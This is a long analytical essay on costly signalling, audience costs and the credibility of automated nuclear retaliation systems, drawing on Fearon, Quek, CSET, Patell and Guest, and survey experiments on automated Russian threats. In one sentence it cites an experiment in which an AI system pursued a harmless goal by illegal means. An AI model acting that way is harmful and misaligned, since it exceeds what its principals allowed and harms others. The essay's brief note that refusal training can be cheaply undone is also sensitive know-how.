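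In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, meaning they never incur or create a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. In the example, the honest government has to give up at least 4 of its 10 to separate itself by sinking costs, but it gives up nothing by tying its hands. However, tied hands also make some governments fight when a rival tests them, where they would otherwise have backed down.

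Fearon recognised that this theory has trouble explaining real bluffs. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) offers a partial answer. Mobilization sinks costs, because a state must pay for it whatever happens, and also ties hands, because it raises the probability of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, states can bluff in equilibrium. Retaliation hardware also has both effects, so Fearon's result doesn't rule out bluffing by a government that has bought it.

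### Costs that fall later and costs the sender can recover

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

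| Kind of cost | When and whether the sender pays | Examples from CSET | Example for a retaliation machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities | Building sensors and launch links |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, pledges to test models | A bond that the owner loses if the machine fails to fire |
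| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | Maintenance and the standing risk of a false alarm |
| Reducible | Now, but it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models, work on standards | Shelters for the war that a launch would start |

CSET defines a costly signal by what a sender would lose by backing down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which a sender bears even if it keeps its word. Who bears the cost also matters. A licensing rule costs companies money, so it is weak evidence of the government's intentions unless the companies' losses hurt the government too.

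Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year. Quek also counts the risks of accident, misuse and loss of control. A live retaliation machine imposes these risks on its owner every day. Unlike a sunk cost, an installment cost is one the sender may later stop bearing, so the counterparty has to believe that the sender will continue to bear it.

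Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. They are expensive now but reduce losses in a war, so a government that expects to fight recovers part of the expense. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. Just before Khrushchev decided to propose a settlement, he received a Soviet military intelligence report of an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Quek interprets both steps as signals of this kind. Similar preparations would suggest that a government takes its retaliation machine seriously, although one that merely feared an attack might make them too.

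Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Participants read that country X had threatened war over territory and that its signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
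| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 2 made the threat more credible than no cost only for reducible costs. The results for the other three kinds fit Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal reveals weak resolve. Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, because the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 in the first column, where all four signals cost nothing. The wording alone therefore made more difference than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did for any kind except reducible costs.

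Quek also describes an earlier experiment in which participants played a signalling game. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to yield whether or not the sender had done so. Altman and Quek (2024) conclude that two other motives, tilting the military balance and paying some of the costs of war in advance, plausibly explain much of what states do.

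### What the spending shows

Building sensors and launch links sinks costs, but the separating condition applies only to the money a bluffer would waste. Suppose the equipment costs 5 and deceiving the rival is worth 4. A bluffer with no other use for the equipment should refuse to buy it. But sensors also warn a president who decides by hand, and the links can carry the president's orders. If these other uses are worth 3, the net cost is only 2, so the bluffer can build everything, leave the automatic trigger disconnected, and still come out ahead.

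The counterparty therefore needs to know what the equipment would be worth without the trigger. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) observe in *The Price of Peace* that standard models tend to assume the meaning of costly signals is obvious. But a rival may know the price of a new radar station without knowing what else the owner would use it for.

Switching on a machine that nobody can override would bind its owner more tightly than any penalty, but it influences the counterparty only if the counterparty can tell that the machine is on. Otherwise, an honest owner bears the risk of an accidental launch, while a bluffer with an identical machine switched off gets the same deterrence without that risk.

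Money spent on software is especially weak evidence. A government might spend ten years writing a launch program, but a second version with one extra condition would cost almost nothing, and an engineer could swap the two in minutes. Patell and Guest (2026) note a similar weakness of AI models in *Demonstrating Restraint*: anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. Spending is stronger evidence if it makes the program hard to change, for example by building the rule into a chip, because a bluffer would want to remain able to change it.

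### Demonstrations

A public test mainly signals capability. Testing a machine in front of a rival risks humiliation, and the risk is greater if the machine is faulty. Suppose a sound machine passes nine tests in ten and a faulty one passes three in ten. Each success then triples the odds that the machine is sound. A rival that starts with even odds will be 75% confident after one success and about 96% confident after three.

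This arithmetic assumes that the rival sees every attempt. If the owner can make five attempts in private and release a film of the best one, a faulty machine has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The audience must also know what it is watching. The Soviet Union tested its Perimeter system in 1984 but kept the system secret, so the test could not publicly demonstrate automatic retaliation.

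Even if a machine passes every test, observers learn little about which rule it will follow later. Suppose one machine launches after a single nuclear explosion on its owner's territory and another waits for a hundred. Both will launch in a test that simulates two hundred. The rival would learn more by choosing the test conditions itself. If the machine has a secret exception covering a tenth of possible situations, 22 tests chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding it. But the owner could load a different program after the observers left.

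Tests are no better at exposing an override. If nobody intervenes during a demonstration, this shows only that nobody wanted to stop a demonstration.

An owner also has reasons to limit what the audience sees. CSET warns that the transparency signalling requires is in tension with the need for security. Letting a rival choose the test conditions might make the machine more believable but less effective, because the rival can learn how to fool the sensors.

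### Why restraint is harder to signal

A dishonest sender may gain more than an honest one from having its promise believed, which reverses the separating condition. Patell and Guest study the possibility that the United States develops AI powerful enough to give it a lasting advantage over every rival. A rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent this. The United States could try to avoid such a war by showing that it would not use the advantage to threaten the rival's existence.

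In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only the United States knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. Suppose this preventive war would cost each side 5, and an aggressive United States would gain 20 from dominating the rival. Avoiding the war is then worth 5 to a restrained United States and 25 to an aggressive one, which also gets to dominate. To separate the two, a sunk cost would have to be below 5, so that a restrained United States would accept it, and above 25, so that an aggressive one would not. No cost can meet both conditions. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because an aggressive government would accept them and wait for its opportunity.

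A penalty for breaking the promise can make it believable. If the United States would face a penalty of at least 20 for domination, even an aggressive government has nothing to gain from it. The rival can then trust the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces. The same holds for reducible costs, such as a deposit that the United States gets back only if it keeps its promise.

Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that penalties that look large today would become trivial. Voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to.

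The second obstacle is that a restrained government may become aggressive, or lose office to one that is. If the rival would lose 50 from being dominated and 5 from fighting a preventive war, it attacks once it puts the chance of this change above one in ten. The calculation assumes that the penalty is smaller than what an aggressive government would gain from domination. A larger penalty would restrain that government too.

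Patell and Guest consider several stronger mechanisms, which they describe as speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the chips might be worth too little to matter, or a powerful United States might take them back by force.
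- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The rival would have to verify the restriction, check that the United States had few unrestricted weapons, and trust that nobody could trick the sensors.
- **Automatic degradation.** A device could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The United States might evade the penalty by building new systems outside the device's reach, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

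Automatic degradation is itself an automated commitment, so the rival would have to find it credible too. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Anyone could read that rule, but a rival would have to inspect a device attached to a military data centre.

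The rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI systems, and that its restricted systems would not help build unrestricted successors. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult when a rival is certain that only the United States will gain the new capabilities. They think many policy measures combined with technical breakthroughs might still achieve it.

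The prospects improve if the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it. With the figures above, the rival attacks only if it puts the overall chance of domination above 10%. It can therefore tolerate up to a 40% chance that the United States would abuse the advantage, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Restraint also becomes easier to signal if the rival expects to catch up, because the promise then has to last only until it does.

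Yoder finds a similar difference between threats and promises in ordinary diplomacy. If a government buys missiles to support a threat it means, it can use them if war comes, which offsets part of what it spent. Giving up missiles to support a promise leaves even an entirely peaceful government more vulnerable to third countries. Peaceful governments therefore hesitate to send strong signals, and hostile ones can easily imitate weak signals. Launch software that blocks a first strike might be an exception if it left the owner's defences intact, but the rival would still have to verify the software.

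Motives are also harder to read behind a promise than behind a threat. Yoder argues that a state making threats wants its opponent to know which issue it cares about most, while a state with hostile aims has reason to disguise them. A government might install software that blocks a first strike because it wants peace with its rival, or only because it fears accidents. If it only fears accidents, it might remove the software once it had fixed the fault that could cause them. Yoder does not consider reassurance impossible, but these difficulties add to the higher belief thresholds that promises between states usually face.

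### A real machine with a hidden override

Suppose a government spends 6 on a visible retaliation system but secretly keeps an override, which it plans to use if the rival seizes the province. The price is between 4 and 10, so the spending appears to prove that the government is honest. But if the sensors and links are worth 3 for other purposes, the net cost is only 3. The rival's belief is worth 4 to this government, so it gains 1 from the deception.

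The rival might demand that the government spend another 2 on something with no other use. That raises the net cost to 5 and makes the deception unprofitable. If the risk of a false alarm reduces the payoff by 2, a government with no override still gains 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. The spending now seems to distinguish that government from a deceptive one.

However, the government that was willing to pay for the machine can still add an override after building it. As long as the rival doesn't find out, the override avoids the loss of 2 from false alarms without weakening deterrence. The money already spent doesn't affect this choice, because it is gone either way. If the rival did attack, the government would rather use the override than suffer the loss of 6 from war. The rival can foresee all this, so no amount spent on construction proves that there is no override.

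The owner could instead give up something that an override requires, such as a staffed control room. But a second switch is easy to hide, which makes this less convincing.

A penalty would help more. Suppose the government loses 8 if the rival takes the province and the machine does not fire. The government would then lose 8 by using the override but only 6 by letting the machine fire, so it lets the machine fire. It could still stop a false alarm without losing anything. The rival could accept that an override exists, provided it believed in the penalty and did not expect the government to escape it by blaming a malfunction. But the same penalty would make a president retaliate by hand, so the machine would add little except the ability to retaliate if the president were dead.

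## Audience costs when a machine is said to decide

A leader who expects to lose office if a declared machine fails to fire has good reason not to invent one. An audience cost is the political penalty for making a public threat or promise and not carrying it out. Voters can impose it at an election, and a party committee or a group of officers can impose it where elections are not free. Schwartz and Horowitz list public threats of this kind next to automated launch systems as ways for leaders to tie their hands, but a public threat leaves the leader free to back down and accept the penalty, while a working machine removes that choice. A real machine therefore needs no audience cost to make it act, but the leader's claim that it exists and is switched on needs an audience cost or something else to make it believable, because the claim itself is cheap talk.

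### How audience costs expose a bluff

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

Suppose that fighting would leave a leader 6 units worse off than conceding, and that each week of confrontation adds 1 unit to the audience cost. A leader who intends to concede should do so early, while the audience cost is low. The longer a leader holds out, the more likely it is that they would fight, and the rival learns this by watching. After six weeks, even the reluctant leader would rather fight than back down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that war can follow if both sides pass that point before either has learned how determined the other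 is. Fearon concluded that democracies, whose leaders face stronger audiences, should be less likely to back down and better at showing what they intend.

For a single announcement about a machine, the earlier calculation of a bluffer's penalty can be put in a general form. Suppose a successful bluff is worth *V*, the rival crosses the line anyway with probability *x*, and a leader who then does nothing pays an audience cost *a*. Bluffing pays only while

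(1 − *x*)*V* > *xa*,

so the audience cost deters the bluff once *a* exceeds *V*(1 − *x*)/*x*. With *V* = 10 and *x* = 0.2, the audience cost must exceed 40, which is four times what the leader hopes to gain.

| Chance that the rival tests the threat | Audience cost needed to deter a bluff worth 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 10 |

Rivals seldom test a threat that frightens them, and a government that claims to have a doomsday machine may reasonably expect never to be tested. So the more frightening the declared machine, the larger the audience cost has to be to make the claim believable.

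Honest owners also risk the audience cost, because their machines can fail. Suppose that cost is 60. A bluffer loses 4 on average (a gain of 8 from the first term minus a loss of 12 from the second). An honest owner whose machine works nine times in ten incurs the cost only if the rival crosses the line and the machine then fails. The probability of this is 0.02, so the expected loss is 1.2. The audience cost still separates the two governments, although the honest one now also expects some loss from tying its hands.

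The theory also fits a standing machine less well than it fits an ultimatum. Snyder and Borghard note that research on audience costs generally deals with threats leaders make during a crisis, not commitments they made well beforehand. A leader who announced a retaliation system ten years ago, or inherited one, has less to lose if it does not retaliate than a leader who announced on television last week that it was now on.

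### What surveys have found

Audience costs are hard to measure in real cases, because leaders who fear them avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem with survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invader out but then does nothing. The outcome is the same in both, so any difference in approval comes from the empty threat. Tomz found such costs across a wide range of conditions.

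*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) puts the loss of approval in Tomz's study at 16 percentage points and repeats the design with 2,226 Americans recruited online. It adds scenarios in which a president promises to stay out and then fights, and others in which a president changes course because of new information.

| What the president did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|
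| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to act and did nothing | 29% |
| Threatened to act and did nothing, after new information | 65% |
| Threatened to act and acted | 53% |
| Promised to stay out and acted | 41% |
| Promised to stay out and acted, after new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for making an empty threat but only 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. The prospect of punishment by voters therefore seems to do less to make pledges of restraint believable, even though these pledges need more belief than most threats do. Levy and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because the threat stated exactly what would set it off, while the promise did not. Respondents may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". If that is right, breaking a promise with a precise trigger rule, such as one carried out by launch software that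 blocks any first strike, might bring a larger penalty than breaking the promise in the survey.

The third row is awkward for the theory, because a president who abandoned a threat after learning something new was 14 points more popular than one who had never threatened anybody. That makes *a* negative in the formula above, so a bluff benefits the president however often the rival tests it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had earlier found a weaker version of the same effect. Levy and colleagues report that study's figures as 33% approval for staying out and 39% for backing down with new information, a difference too small to rule out chance. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that even a thin justification helps. Donald Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the audience cost of backing down by saying that it was in America's interest, and Democrats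 accepted this from Trump.

These surveys probably overstate how well the excuse works. Respondents in the study by Levy and colleagues read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the retreat. In a real crisis, voters would hear this from the president, and the opposition would dispute it.

### Three excuses that a machine provides

If a rival crosses the line and nothing happens, a leader who declared an automated response can say that the trigger was not met, that the system failed, or that somebody overrode it. The presidents in the surveys above made their own decisions, so what follows about machines is mostly inferred from related evidence.

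Even a moderately good excuse can make bluffing worthwhile. Suppose the audience cost is again 60, but the public accepts the excuse with probability *e* and then imposes no cost. The expected audience cost is 60(1 − *e*), which falls below the 40 needed to deter bluffing once *e* is above one-third.

A leader can deny breaking a commitment by saying that the trigger was not met. Leaders used this excuse long before automation. Snyder and Borghard give the example of arguing that an opponent's missiles are not the offensive kind covered by the threat. When a machine is said to decide, how well the excuse works depends on the published rule. Everyone would know whether a nuclear weapon had exploded in the capital, but nobody outside the government could check whether secret thresholds for radiation, pressure and lost communications had been met. The excuse also has a drawback abroad, because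 the rival learns from it that the same act will be safe next time.

An experiment on nuclear threats supports the idea that vague wording protects leaders. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in 2000 of a "commitment trap", in which a president who hints at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack later feels bound to carry it out. To test this, researchers showed 1,001 American adults a message from a fictional President Smith about an expected North Korean chemical attack. In one version, he made no threat. In another, he promised an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table. In a third, he specifically mentioned the nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

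When the response was conventional, the president who had made the vague threat was about as popular as the one who had made none, while the president who had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons was significantly less popular. In a follow-up experiment, respondents thought nuclear use about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so they understood the hint but apparently did not treat it as a promise. After a vague threat, the president lost more approval by using nuclear weapons than by not using them, and neither kind of threat increased respondents' support for a nuclear response.

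A declaration that a machine will launch under a stated condition resembles the experiment's explicit threat, so abandoning it should bring higher audience costs than abandoning the usual talk of "all options". But the president in this experiment still struck back with conventional weapons. A leader whose machine does nothing would have to order such a strike to match that case, and the experiment gives no figure for a leader who absorbs the attack. The vague threat was also vague about the response, not the trigger, so the experiment supports the first excuse only by analogy.

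A leader who uses the second excuse, that the system failed, maintains that the threat was real but concedes that the system did not work. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, gives two reasons why an audience might punish a leader who backs down: a bluff damages the country's reputation, and it suggests that the leader is incompetent. Blaming a malfunction rebuts the first charge but strengthens the second. Unlike the new information that pleased respondents, a malfunction also does not show that holding back was wise. The excuse appeals to bluffers because outsiders cannot tell a broken machine from an imaginary one. An audience that forgives real failures will therefore also forgive invented ones, unless somebody can inspect the machine.

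The nearest test of the excuse "the machine did it" suggests that people still blame the human. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Respondents put slightly more blame on a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice than on one who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale, but this difference disappeared in a second study. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that people thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm was abdicating a duty to decide.

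However, the judge could have ignored the advice, which a leader with a true doomsday machine could not do. Blame may shift further when a machine acts by itself. In an experiment where a person gave an AI system a harmless goal and the system pursued it by illegal means, participants blamed the system more than the person. The title of a talk in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026), "The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame", suggests that a manual control may bring the blame back to people. None of these results comes from a military crisis, and all of them concern blame for harm that occurred, not blame for a punishment that a leader's machine failed to carry out.

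In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people facing a real moral decision handed it to an AI more readily than to another person, partly to shift responsibility. A rival could therefore suspect that a government announced that a machine would decide in order to avoid blame for the outcome rather than to bind itself.

The third excuse, the override, is probably the most popular at home and the most damaging abroad. A leader could say that the sensors had misread the attack, or that millions would have died for nothing, and that a responsible officer stopped the launch in time. This resembles the new information that turned a loss of 22 points into a gain of 14 in the survey by Levy and colleagues. It would also confirm rivals' suspicions that someone could still intervene. A leader who had bluffed about having such a machine could tell the same story and gain credit for mercy, but could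 never again credibly claim that nobody can intervene.

Blaming a subordinate for the override is less attractive. It spares the leader the charge of cowardice but raises the question of who controls the nuclear weapons.

### Whether leaders pay in real crises

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who incurred audience costs and found hardly any. They examined several crises closely, including the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, but found no clear case in which a public that had opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who punished leaders had usually wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat.

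They give four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Voters also care about national honour whether or not the leader has threatened anything. Authoritarian rivals often don't think about the democratic leader's voters, because people tend to see an opponent as a single actor with fixed intentions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also found no evidence of audience costs in a dozen great-power crises, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*.

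Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid audience costs by making only the threats they are willing to carry out, so historians will rarely see one punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but answer that the theory needs leaders to take a real risk of punishment, and that some leaders do get caught making empty threats. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the cost by drawing attention to a failure to follow through that news coverage might pass over.

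An audience cost can push a reluctant leader into carrying out a threat only if it outweighs the cost of fighting. Tomz had shown that voters punish empty threats, but had not compared this with the political cost of war. To make that comparison possible, Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. Even if the audience cost is larger, critics can still object that leaders seldom make such threats or that rivals seldom notice the voters.

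For automated threats, the first and last of the four objections are the most serious. A machine that nobody can stop is an extreme case of the commitment that leaders avoid, so a rival should wonder why this leader made an exception. The rival must also believe that voters heard about the machine, would notice if it failed to act, would reject the excuses, and would then punish the leader. If each of these has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 0.41. An audience cost of 60 then has an expected value of about 25, well below the 40 needed to deter the bluff.

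### Audiences in authoritarian states

Weeks argued that some autocrats can also use audience costs. A leader can create them if a group at home is able and willing to remove the leader and dislikes backing down, and if foreigners can see that removal is possible. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, senior officials did not owe their careers to one person, and nearly all of them kept their posts when they removed Khrushchev in 1964. Officials under a ruler such as Saddam Hussein, who controlled the security services and appointments, had neither the means nor the incentive to remove him.

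To test this, Weeks looked at military disputes between 1946 and 1999 and asked how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own. Less resistance would suggest that the target took the challenger seriously. After allowing for military power, geography, alliances and the issue at stake, the estimated probabilities were:

| Type of government making the challenge | Probability that the target resists |
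|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 0.27 |
| Single-party state | about 0.27 |
| Military regime | about 0.37 |
| New democracy | 0.44 |
| Personal dictatorship | 0.48 |

This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed an audience punishing a leader. Snyder and Borghard object that standard dispute datasets contain many cases with no threat relevant to the theory. Their objection also applies to Weeks's data, which include uses of force as well as explicit threats.

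The finding still changes which leaders might be believed when they announce a machine. A politburo could hold a leader to a declaration as firmly as an electorate could, but it would judge different things. Its members may know whether the machine exists, so an empty declaration would not deceive them, and some might have approved the bluff. They would punish the leader for getting caught, because exposure damages the country, and they would not be fooled by technical excuses that might satisfy voters. The rival also has to know that such a group exists and that the leader cannot simply dismiss it. A personal dictator who announces a doomsday machine can offer the rival almost no assurance of this kind.

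### Private declarations and other audiences

An audience can punish a leader only for what it hears about. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly assumes a free press, because voters otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. Even a free press would have trouble reporting on an automated retaliation system. Reporters could establish that an attack took place and that no missiles were launched in response, but secrecy laws would keep them from finding out whether the machine ever existed.

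A government could instead tell its rival about the machine in private. This creates no domestic audience cost, so a bluffer risks only its standing with that one rival. Leaders nevertheless often prefer privacy. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that when the stakes are modest, presidents give up the extra credibility of a public threat unless they are confident of winning a fight, because public attention makes a bad outcome more politically damaging. A private warning also lets the rival yield without seeming to. An explicit public ultimatum, as Snyder and Borghard note, engages the target's honour as well as the threatener's.

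The sender does not entirely control whether a threat stays private. In *Life*, Harriman published Khrushchev's private remark about automatic rockets. A listener who repeats a private threat can create an audience for it, although voters may not hold a leader to words that reached them through an opponent.

Allies have long influenced what the United States declares about its nuclear weapons, and they are harder to satisfy with excuses. An ally that relies on another country's retaliation system is equally unprotected whether the machine broke, never existed or had a hidden switch. It can then build its own weapons or seek another protector, and a government that fears this has a reason not to bluff even if its own voters would forgive it. But allies also live close to the likely battlefield, so some would be relieved to learn that the machine had not fired.

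A firm's customers and suppliers see more of what its software does than outsiders see of a government's, because each transaction leaves a record. If a firm declares a fixed purchasing cap and then pays more, at least one supplier knows the cap was false and can tell others. Courts can also demand documents, including code and logs, which makes a false story about a malfunction much riskier for a firm than for a government protected by official secrecy.

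A contract can make the software irrelevant. Suppose the buyer in the earlier house sale backs its claim of a $16,000 cap with an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party, of the kind Schelling described. Paying $19,000 would then leave the buyer $4,000 worse off instead of $1,000 better off, so it refuses whether or not the program exists. The seller only has to read the contract, and a court can enforce it by checking the sale price. This works only if the third party can't be persuaded to waive the penalty.

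## Experiments on whether automated threats are believed

No court can enforce a nuclear threat, and there is almost no historical data on governments using automated launch systems to coerce each other, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. They asked members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) how they would respond to a Russian nuclear threat and varied whether Putin or a computer would carry it out.

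### The Estonian scenario

The story is set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine formally ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

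In the first study, half the respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed he had given the order to his military. The other half read that the response would be completely automated. Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. This group read that the agencies had confirmed both the order and that the system was on.

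Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining in the missile or air strikes, a measure of the threat's effectiveness. Finally, they judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO stayed behind the line.

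Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 adults for the first study in September 2023 and about 1,060 for the second in February 2024, both through the online survey platform Prolific. For the second study, they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. They kept this milder wording for the third study, in which the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs in October 2024.

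| Respondents | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to cross the line | Effect on perceived accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | Up 12.3 points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 adults | Up | Lower, but not statistically significant | Up |
| 117 MPs | None (about 39% either way) | Support fell about 9 points | No significant change |

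Even in the first study, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's obligation to Estonia and to some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

The first study's wording may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents who read that Putin would make the final decision were reminded that he could still back down, so the human threat may have looked weaker than usual. But the effect on credibility remained after those sentences were removed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later magazine article (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), puts the effect at over 13 points, apparently for the second study, so it does not seem to have shrunk.

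In all three studies, the automated threat also differed from the basic one in its trigger. The basic threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, while the computer would react to a NATO missile launch or aircraft deployment, with no location specified. Some of the extra fear of accidents may therefore come from the looser trigger rather than from automation.

### What the MPs' answers can show

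Because so few MPs took part, each one read both threats, in random order. This within-subjects design gets more information from a small sample, since each MP's answers to the two threats can be compared. But it also lets the MPs see what the researchers are varying, so they might exaggerate the difference to give the expected answer, or play it down to look consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research that found little distortion of either kind, and neither kind would easily explain why the MPs changed their answers about crossing the line but not about the chance of nuclear use.

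The change of design makes it hard to say why the MPs differed from the public. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better, though they add that the average MP is far from an expert. They also suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. But the MPs also saw both versions of the threat, unlike the public, and there were only 117 of them, so a shift of nine points is about ten or eleven MPs.

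### The missing comparison with a vague threat

The published article compares two explicit nuclear threats and leaves a third condition, an ambiguous threat, to its appendix. An earlier draft gave the ambiguous threat a much larger role. In the ambiguous version of the story, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and said Russian radar and satellites could detect them, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Everyone in the first study read this version and answered questions about it before reading one of the explicit threats.

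Mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect on the public. The share who thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the vague threat, 38.5% after the explicit human threat and 39.1% after the automated one, so nearly all the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit. The MPs' reluctance to cross the line rose by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale when the threat became explicit and by another 0.18 when it became automated.

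The choice of comparison also affects how much an automated threat appears to harm the country making it. Compared with the vague threat, explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made them more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating an explicit threat, rather than keeping it under human control, had no significant effect on any of these. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because alarm about Russia was already high and had little room to rise.

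The published finding that automation has few extra drawbacks therefore applies to a government that has already made an explicit nuclear threat. Governments usually prefer hints, and one that went straight from hints to a doomsday machine would also provoke the reaction that explicit threats do.

### Whether the answers fit the thresholds

The earlier formula for a threat that might also go off by accident can be used to check these results. The threat's credibility, *p*, must be higher if there is some probability, *r*, that the machine will punish a counterparty that holds back. With the same military figures as before, each extra percentage point of *r* raises the required *p* by 0.9 percentage points.

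In the first study, automation raised *p* by 12.3 points and *r* by about 13. The threshold therefore rose by about 11.7 points, cancelling nearly all the gain in credibility. Respondents who reasoned this way would hardly have changed their minds, but the share strongly opposed to crossing the line almost doubled.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents may help the threatener, because the target will back down to avoid one. This is right only if backing down reduces the danger, for instance because Russia would switch the machine off after the crisis. In the accident question, NATO had stayed behind the line, so a respondent who took it literally could not escape the risk by yielding. A follow-up question about how long the machine would stay on would help establish whether respondents thought backing down would reduce the danger.

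The MPs' answers fit the formula even less well. Automation raised their estimate of *p* by 0.6 points and their estimate of *r* by 1.6 points, which should have made them very slightly more willing to cross the line. They became less willing, and Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess of 39% for both threats but feel less sure of it for the computer, which is unfamiliar and which nobody can bargain with. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. But someone who cares only about averages would treat a firm 39% the same as an even chance of 10% or 68%, so the explanation works only if MPs give extra weight to the worst case. The comparison with Pascal also fails if taken literally. If nuclear war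 were an infinite loss, any chance that Putin would order a launch himself would be enough to make MPs yield, and the computer would make no difference.

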